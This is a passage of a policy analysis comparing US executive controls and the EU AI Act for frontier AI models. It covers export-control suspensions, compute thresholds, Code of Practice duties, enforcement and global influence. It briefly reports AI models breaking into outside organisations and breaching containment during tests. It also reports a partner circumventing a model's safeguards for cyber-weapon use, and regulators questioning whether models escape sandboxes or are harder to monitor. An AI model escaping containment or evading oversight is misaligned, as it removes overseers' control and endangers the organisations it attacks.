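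The two sides disagreed sharply about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, so some observers suspected retaliation. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access by the next day. Bove (2026) described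 a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI avoided a confrontation by releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested, and giving the government their names. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

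Critics on the left and right reached similar conclusions. Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress analysis, works at the Center, a liberal think tank. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of preapproval. Those descriptions fit June and July 2026 well, when one company had lost its models and the next was waiting for permission. It is harder to know whether they describe a lasting system, because the framework is secret.

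### Statutes compared with executive control

Executive control is much faster than legislation. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the letter, while the EU took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal to enforceable rules for models. That difference matters a great deal if a model helps attackers break into hospitals or power grids. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process. But legislatures can move faster than the EU did. California introduced, passed and began to apply SB 53 within about a year. Legislatures can also write emergency powers into a law in advance, as the EU did in the AI Act, which lets the Commission have a model withdrawn.

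The statutes are clearly better than the June order at giving developers published criteria. A developer can count its training operations to see whether it has passed the European or Californian threshold, but under the June order it has to ask the NSA. James Sanders of CNAS acknowledges that secrecy gives officials more freedom to adjust the threshold as models improve, but he notes that the public then has to trust them to use that freedom properly. Anthropic had even less warning of the government's decision, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls "entirely arbitrary" because no formal test or agreed threshold lay behind it.

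Companies also have weaker protection in court in the United States than in the EU. A company can challenge a Commission decision under the AI Act in the EU's courts. The June order creates no rights enforceable against the government, and American law limits challenges to export controls. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a 2021 case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decisions in dispute. Moloney (2025) finds limited court review and little transparency in another part of the export control system, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies.

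The Anthropic letter would have been a good test, because its legal basis was doubtful. Export controls cover "technology" that a company sends abroad or releases to a foreigner. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating that exchange as a release of the model "a considerable stretch". The essay also calls it odd that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, while restricting foreigners of every nationality.

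The government's best reply is that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But export rules generally do not treat possible access to a technology as a release. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

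Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the Commerce Department may have to send more private letters of this kind unless the government adopts broader safety rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. If the Senate also passed it, the department's letters restricting foreign access would have a firmer legal basis, but the department still would not have to publish a safety standard.

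Executive control is also easier to undo than legislation. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next president could revoke the June 2026 order the same way. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, by contrast, Parliament and the Council had to pass a new law in public.

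## How European rules reach a developer in California

A Californian company that trains a large language model in Texas and has no office in Europe is still subject to the AI Act if it sells access to the model in Paris or Berlin. Article 2 covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act is modelled on EU product-safety law, which applies to American toymakers in the same way.

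### When a model is on the European market

A company "places a model on the market" when it first makes the model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free download counts. The AI Act's preamble also mentions access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's own servers, so the weights can stay in Texas. The Act applies as soon as a company offers such a service in Europe, whereas the US Commerce Department had to stretch export law to treat a foreigner's use of Anthropic's Fable as an export.

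A company that builds a model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, places the model on the market when it launches the product in the EU. It can stay outside the rules by withholding the model from the EU, and some companies delay products there. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the second company takes on the developer's duties.

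The Act's rules for AI systems, meaning finished products, reach further than its rules for models. They also cover a foreign provider if someone uses its system's output in the EU (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Before launching in the EU, a Californian company must appoint a representative there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative makes the developer easier to contact, but the EU's power over a foreign company comes mainly from the company's wish to sell in Europe. A developer with no European assets could try to ignore a fine, but would risk losing its European customers.

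### Counting the training operations

Suppose the company's model has 400 billion parameters, another word for weights, and learns from 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments in its training text. Developers usually estimate the number of operations as six times the parameters times the tokens. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives:

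6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. But it is about a third of California's 10^26, so this model would not by itself make the company a frontier developer under SB 53. The example is realistic, since Meta released a model of almost exactly this size, the largest version of Llama 3.1, in July 2024.

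A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens crosses the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a rough test of whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is a general-purpose model. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that figure with just over one billion parameters.

The simple formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would not apply even though the model might be very capable. The formula can also miss computing that counts under the Act. Besides the main training run, the Act's preamble includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, either of which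 could push a model over the threshold.

The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, can start that process, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but it has the extra duties unless the Commission agrees.

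The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they usually know before training ends. European supervision can therefore begin while the model is still training in Texas, months before any European can use it.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Our Californian company is subject to both sets of duties.

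| Duty | Who has it | Where to find detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model's design, training and testing, and give this to the AI Office on request | All providers | Code of Practice, Transparency chapter |
| Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | All providers | Code of Practice, Transparency chapter |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers | Code of Practice, Copyright chapter |
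| Publish a summary of the training content | All providers | Separate Commission template |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Providers of models with systemic risk | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of models with systemic risk | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter |
| Record and report serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter |
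| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | Providers of models with systemic risk | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter |

EU law lets the owner of a text or picture reserve it from commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires a developer's copyright policy to respect such reservations. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. EU regulators could therefore question a company's copyright policy even if it copied the material in Texas and persuaded an American court that this was lawful. The company would have a serious argument against applying the duty to training abroad, because the preamble guides the interpretation of the Act but is not binding, and copyright law normally applies only in the country where someone makes the copy.

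"Systemic risk" means large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. Examples in the Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of the public and damage to fundamental rights. The Act does not prescribe particular tests for any of these, so the Code of Practice is very important.

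### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code has three chapters, written by independent experts, and a company can sign some without the others.

The Transparency chapter consists mainly of a form. The developer fills in details of the model's size, training data, and computing and energy use, keeps them up to date, and supplies those that the AI Office or a customer requests and is entitled to see.

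The Copyright chapter is more demanding. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls when they collect data from the web, to avoid sites known for piracy, and to obey robots.txt, the file websites use to mark what automated collectors should leave alone. They also have to limit the risk that a model reproduces protected works, and give rights holders a way to complain.

The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The company first writes a framework describing how it will measure dangerous capabilities and how much risk it will accept. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and look for other risks. It then tests the model and compares the results with its own limits. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold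 back the model. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

When the model goes on sale, the AI Office should receive a report explaining why the company thinks the risks are acceptable. If something later goes wrong, a first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

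The developer chooses its own limits for acceptable risk. The AI Office can object that they are too loose, but it has no official number to compare them with. Two signatories could follow the same chapter and reach different decisions about similar models.

### Who signed

Most of the best-known developers have signed the whole Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28. The September 2026 version of the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21. One company had joined and eight had left, but those eight were little-known companies such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the drop is weak evidence about frontier developers. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's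 *General FAQ*, and the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years.

| Company | Chapters signed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | All three | Facing formal questions from the Commission about safety incidents |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | All three | The Commission has not publicly named them in an inquiry under the AI Act |
| xAI | Safety and Security | Must show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways |
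| Meta | None | Must show compliance with all its duties in other ways |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | None | Have the same duties for models they offer in the EU |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe. His complaint about scope is partly fair, because the Act requires a copyright policy but does not mention piracy sites or robots.txt, and it does not set deadlines in days for reporting incidents. But a code that added no detail would not help developers comply, and Meta could still meet the Act's requirements another way.

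xAI objected to much less. It accepted the Safety and Security chapter, which is the most burdensome for a frontier developer, and called the copyright rules an overreach. This makes it harder to dismiss the safety chapter as unworkable, since a company that was openly hostile to the rest of the Code agreed to it.

Meta has cooperated with Brussels on some matters. In summer 2026 it accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). More than 180 organisations were on the code's first list of signatories.

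The European Commission has promised that, for companies that sign the Code, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign can expect more, and more detailed, requests for information, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the Commission keeps to this, Meta, which has not signed, should get closer scrutiny than Google, which has, for a comparable model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most public trouble so far, have signed the full Code.

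### From a question to a fine

If informal technical talks don't settle a problem, the AI Act gives the Commission a series of stronger powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission can formally request the documents a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company for not answering.

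Under Article 92, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, says this can include access to the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests and see what the evaluators are looking for.

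Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A company can avoid a dispute by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often change their conduct without a formal finding that they broke the law.

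Before it can fine a company under Article 101, the Commission must open proceedings and send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can challenge a final decision in the EU's courts. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information restart the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

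Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This power is in the Commission's own procedural rules, so a company facing such an order would probably ask the courts whether the Act allows it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of it, and one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion.

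This formula allows proportionally larger fines for smaller developers. If Mistral's turnover matched its annualised revenue of about $400 million in early 2026, its maximum fine would be a little over 4% of turnover, a larger share than Google or OpenAI could face. Actual fines can be lower, though, and the Commission must take account of how serious an infringement is and how long it lasted.

The same maximum fine applies whether a developer breaks the rules on models, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure, so it can't lower the maximum by withholding evidence.

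### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, about three weeks after the Commission received its new powers, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Each was headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the heading suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and had found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

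Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to only some developers of the most advanced models because the AI Office had already talked closely with others. The questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor use after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

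More than 30 companies, which is more than have signed the Code, received separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen said these companies had either not published their summary of training data or not replied to informal enquiries. The duty to publish a summary had taken effect a year earlier, but some may not have had to comply yet, since developers have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Even so, many providers seem to have done little about one of the Act's most basic requirements while nobody could enforce it.

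The Commission's tone sharpened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report that Constantin cites.

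The Commission contacted both companies again in November. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked them to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Some of the questions came from the panel. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine.

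It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened in those tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the problem, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that Virkkunen maintains the existing law can deal with rogue systems.

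The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. On that reading, the Commission could not supervise every experiment in a Californian laboratory, but it could ask how safely a company had developed a model once the company sold it in Europe. The exemption is also hard to apply if the model was already on sale when it was tested. The Commission can ask questions without settling whether the exemption applies, but a company would almost certainly use the exemption to contest a fine.

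Others want the Commission to go further. Three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market withdrawals and fines. They also asked for the capacity to check developers' claims about computing and test results, since the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, who warned in 2023 that Parliament's plans would cover harmless activities, now says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

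### A safety unit of about 40 people

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a minority supervise frontier models. Before August, Virkkunen told Parliament that over 40 worked in the office's AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number at 36. The counts may differ because they were taken on different dates or include different staff.

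These people have to read safety frameworks and model reports, follow up on incidents, judge risks in fields as different as virology and cybersecurity, and keep up with release schedules set in California and China. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, which will bring more evidence but also more work. Christoph warned in May that the AI Omnibus would add to this work by making the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

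Britain's AI Security Institute has more than twice as many technical experts but, unlike the EU, it cannot compel a company to cooperate. The EU's forty staff can send detailed questions and assess the answers, but they would probably struggle to run thorough evaluations of several frontier models at once. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

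Outside help can fill part of the gap. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the Scientific Panel, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. If a majority agrees, the panel can formally alert the AI Office about a model, which gives the Commission grounds to use its powers. The Commission can also hire evaluators, but must check their ties to AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified candidates, because developers are important customers for this kind of testing.

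### How the Digital Services Act began

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, is the best guide to what comes next. Under that law too, the Commission itself supervises the largest companies, most of which are American.

| | DSA, largest platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce from | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal information requests | October 2023 | August 2026 |
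| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None announced by early December 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025, €120 million for X | None |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office sent its first questions sooner than the DSA team did, but at this stage the DSA team was about to open its first case or had just done so. Christoph points out that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. Its evidence was also easier to gather, because anyone can check whether a social network has a button for reporting illegal posts, while most of the evidence on how a laboratory contains its models is inside the laboratory.

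DSA cases have also tended to move slowly and end in negotiation. Meta has just settled an investigation that the Commission opened in April 2024, avoiding a fine by agreeing to let Europeans report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). On 3 December the Commission also accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (Digital Journal, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026).

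At the DSA's pace, the first fine for an AI developer would come in late 2028. A social network changes fairly little in two years, but a frontier developer may have replaced the model in question several times by then. Interim measures and market withdrawal therefore matter much more than fines when a danger is urgent, and the Commission has not yet used either against an AI model.

OpenAI is now subject to both laws. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, which exposes the company to that law's higher maximum fine. The policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the DSA as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and minors. The DSA does not regulate how OpenAI trains the underlying models, so the Commission still has to rely on the AI Act for that, and the team working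 on that Act is much smaller.

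## Whether other countries and companies follow the European rules

The AI Act would matter far more if it changed what companies and governments do outside Europe. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that EU rules often spread abroad, without treaties or other governments' cooperation, because companies want access to the European market. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules everywhere because one product is simpler to run than several. It is de jure when other governments pass similar laws, partly because companies that already follow the EU's rules lobby against conflicting ones at home.

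Privacy law is the main precedent. *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022) notes that many websites around the world ask visitors to accept cookies because EU law requires it. Crum adds that Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards for their global markets, and that the GDPR inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, called in 2019 for a GDPR for AI.

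The GDPR gave foreign governments a reason to copy it, because it restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU but makes them easier for countries with comparable protection. The AI Act offers no similar benefit to countries that copy its rules on AI models.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, customers who cannot move away, and a product that is costly to split by region. Frontier models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

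The EU has about 450 million consumers, many of them well off. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine implies that at least 45 million people in the EU, a tenth of the population, use its search function each month. OpenAI would lose a lot of users by leaving the EU, though Europe is worth less to the company than user numbers suggest if many of them pay nothing.

Almada and Radu (2024) rate the EU's regulatory capacity highly in *The Brussels Side-Effect*. They cite its expert groups on AI and its decades of experience with product safety, and think few jurisdictions besides the United States and China can match that capacity. The product safety experience helps more with medical devices than with frontier models, which the Commission supervises with a safety unit of about 40 people.

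The rules also need to be strict enough that following them satisfies every other government's rules. Almada and Radu thought this was true of the rules for models with systemic risk, the bans, and parts of the high-risk rules. It was less true of lower-risk systems, because China already had stricter rules on recommendation algorithms. American state laws have since made it less true of frontier models too. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents will be shorter than most of the deadlines in the Code of Practice.

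The fourth condition is the easiest to meet because consumers stay where they are. A bank can move a trade from Paris to New York to escape a rule, but a developer can't escape the AI Act by moving its office, since the Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe. Almada and Radu note that a company can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that its system does not pose a high risk. The computing threshold for models leaves much less room for this.

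There is disagreement about whether it is costly to make separate versions of a frontier model for different markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. Christoph argues that AI differs from data protection, for which companies had to rebuild their systems, because a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the Code will in practice follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model for each market is costly. Christoph accepts that frontier models may become an exception if reducing risk requires changes to the model. The two arguments largely concern different duties, Christoph's documentation and Iradukunda's safety measures. A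 simple model of the company's choice makes the difference clearer.

### The company's choice

Suppose a developer expects a yearly profit of P in Europe before the cost of a new rule. Complying in Europe costs C. Keeping a separate version for Europe costs a further S, while following the rule in the rest of the world as well costs a further W. The company can:

- leave Europe and earn nothing there;
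- keep two versions and earn P − C − S;
- follow the rule worldwide and earn P − C − W.

A company stays in the European market if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying with the rules in Europe plus either the cost of maintaining a separate European version of its product or the extra cost of following the rules worldwide, whichever is lower. If it stays, it follows the rules worldwide when that costs less than maintaining a separate version.

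The numbers below are invented and are in millions of euros a year. The AI Act prescribes neither of the two rules in this example. The first requires the developer to remove hazardous biology texts from its training data, and the second requires it to spend two more months on checks before a launch.

| | Rule on training | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in Europe before the rule (P) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
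| Cost of complying in Europe (C) | 100 | 100 |
| Extra cost of two versions (S) | 1,000, for a second training run | 10, for a separate launch |
| Extra cost of complying worldwide (W) | 150, for a slightly less useful model | 400, for two months of lost sales |
| Result with two versions | 900 | 1,890 |
| Result with worldwide compliance | 1,750 | 1,500 |
| Best choice | Comply worldwide | Comply only in Europe |

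The company follows the training rule everywhere because a second training run would cost far more than selling everyone the same model. It follows the release rule only in Europe because a later European launch is cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive kind of split "early forking", in which a developer changes a basic feature early and then has to maintain two sets of technology.

If the European profit were only 200, the training rule would make the company leave Europe, since even the cheaper way of staying would lose 50. Under the release rule, it would still make a profit of 90. A rule that is hard to follow in Europe alone can therefore lead a company to comply worldwide or to withdraw its product from Europe, depending on how much the European market is worth. W can also be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers elsewhere may see compliance with EU rules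 as a sign that a product is trustworthy, in which case the company gains by complying everywhere.

Several of the AI Act's duties are hard to limit to Europe. A developer has to protect a model's weights wherever it stores them, because a thief who copies them in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. If it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, it will usually sell that model everywhere, and it needs to test the model only once. Other duties are easy to limit to Europe, such as appointing a European representative, reporting to the AI Office and labelling outputs. Developers can also choose a separate European launch date, and some already launch later there. They must publish a summary of training content only for models they sell in the EU, but anyone in the world can read it.

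The model also implies that worldwide compliance is not always evidence of a Brussels effect. If a company would have tested for biological risks anyway, the European rule does not add to its costs or change its behavior.

### What researchers predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung expected both forms of the effect for parts of the law. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to follow the rules for high-risk systems outside Europe. They considered this most likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers, and certain legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring and government systems, because those markets are more regional. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, but they thought developers might still build such models to EU requirements so that customers' products would comply by default.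 They expected the EU's close trading partners to copy the rules most, and China to copy them more than the United States would.

In his Brookings analysis, Alex Engler expected a more limited effect. LinkedIn's hiring algorithms learn from a single worldwide network, so changing them for Europe would probably change them everywhere. But a company that builds a separate hiring model for each employer could follow the rules only for its European clients. Engler thought notices telling people they are talking to a chatbot would spread to websites worldwide, because adding one is trivial. He expected them to spread less among phone apps, which companies often already adapt to each country. He expected worldwide compliance with the rules for AI in physical products, but he also expected foreign companies and international standards bodies to help write the detailed standards.

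Almada and Radu also expected the AI Act's rules to spread only to a limited extent, but worried that weak protection of fundamental rights would spread with them. Product-safety law measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. That works badly for harms to fundamental rights that are difficult to quantify or that build up from many small acts. This weak protection would spread if companies everywhere treated compliance with the Act as proof that a system respects rights. Almada and Radu thought foreign legislatures were less likely than companies to repeat the problem, because most legislatures have fuller powers to protect rights than the EU does.

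Most of these predictions were about high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus has postponed the rules for those systems, so it is too early to judge the predictions by what companies do. But we can already check what other governments have done and how frontier developers have responded to the rules for models.

### What other governments have done

Schwab and colleagues compared the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. By 30 July 2026, eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in each area. But only 85 of the 382 provisions they found, or 22%, were in binding law, and more than half of those belonged to the EU and Brazil. Half the jurisdictions had no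 binding provision of their own.

The researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act and acknowledge that this favours the EU. That could make a country with a different approach appear to have fewer provisions than it does, but it doesn't explain why so few of the provisions they did find are binding.

They also found that other countries have adopted the Act's category of high-risk systems much more than its rules for models, which are the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers. No jurisdiction outside the EU has adopted the category of general-purpose AI models by name.

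**South Korea** has come closest to following the European rules. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and a decree of January 2026 added a computing threshold. Only South Korea and the EU base duties on a property of the model itself. But the Korean threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. The EU presumes that a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, like the example from Texas in the previous section, has systemic risk, but such a model falls outside the Korean category.

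The Korean law is also much weaker. According to CEPA, its maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, and it requires no outside audit before launch. It also comes with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies. As of July it had no channel for reporting serious incidents, though the government was consulting on further rules for the most powerful models. Schwab and colleagues' detailed count includes a Korean article among the binding testing duties on model developers, but their summary says that only the EU has such a duty.

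**Brazil** has a bill that sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the AI Act does. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry lobbying weakened some of the high-risk provisions. The bill was still in committee at the end of July 2026. Meanwhile, Brazil has made binding rules by other routes. Its courts, for example, must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and its electoral authority regulates synthetic campaign material. Neither rule applies to the company that built the model. Brazil was quick to follow the GDPR, so its hesitation over AI is some evidence that the AI Act is harder to export than the GDPR.

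Canada began work on a similar law in 2022, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government was unlikely to propose another general law because it wants to promote commercial use of AI. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

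**Japan** has no binding rules for general-purpose models, but its government has more influence than this suggests. A Japanese expert whom the researchers interviewed said that companies there understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Guidelines from 2026 also require companies that sell generative AI to the government to test it before release and after major updates. Japan is using its own administrative habits and its power as a customer, and there is little sign that it took the method from the EU.

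Several less wealthy countries have drafted stricter laws. Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would impose duties on developers. Chile's government rewrote its bill along the lines of the AI Act, according to one expert, but the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area it generally has to adopt the EU's single-market laws.

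Switzerland has rejected the EU's approach in favor of targeted changes to existing laws, and the United Kingdom has no general AI law. This counts against the prediction that close trading partners would copy the Act. CEPA attributes the reluctance to the Act's complexity and to its requirement that companies pay for compliance before they can sell anything. Political timing probably matters too. Crum notes that the Trump administration has pushed back against European digital rules, and that China became less interested in cooperating on regulation after DeepSeek's success.

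Crum proposes a different theory, "experimentalist governance", in which governments watch each other's experiments and copy selectively when nobody knows which rules work. In this theory, the EU learns as much from others as they learn from it. The theory fits South Korea well, since it took the idea of a computing threshold but set its own level and chose far lighter penalties.

### Whether California and New York copied the EU

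California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act resemble the Code of Practice, since all three rely on safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The Code came out in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, and drafts had been public since November 2024, so American legislators could have borrowed from it.

The details of AI laws in California and South Korea suggest that they mostly did not follow the European rules. California's SB 53 attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no direct counterpart to either in the EU's rules. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's order of October 2023 and California's vetoed SB 1047. Spain's draft of the AI Act used the same threshold a month after Biden's order, which suggests that the order may have influenced the EU's drafting.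 South Korea's threshold also matches the American figure.

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act before the final Code existed, and the later changes followed California's law, so that law was New York's closest model.

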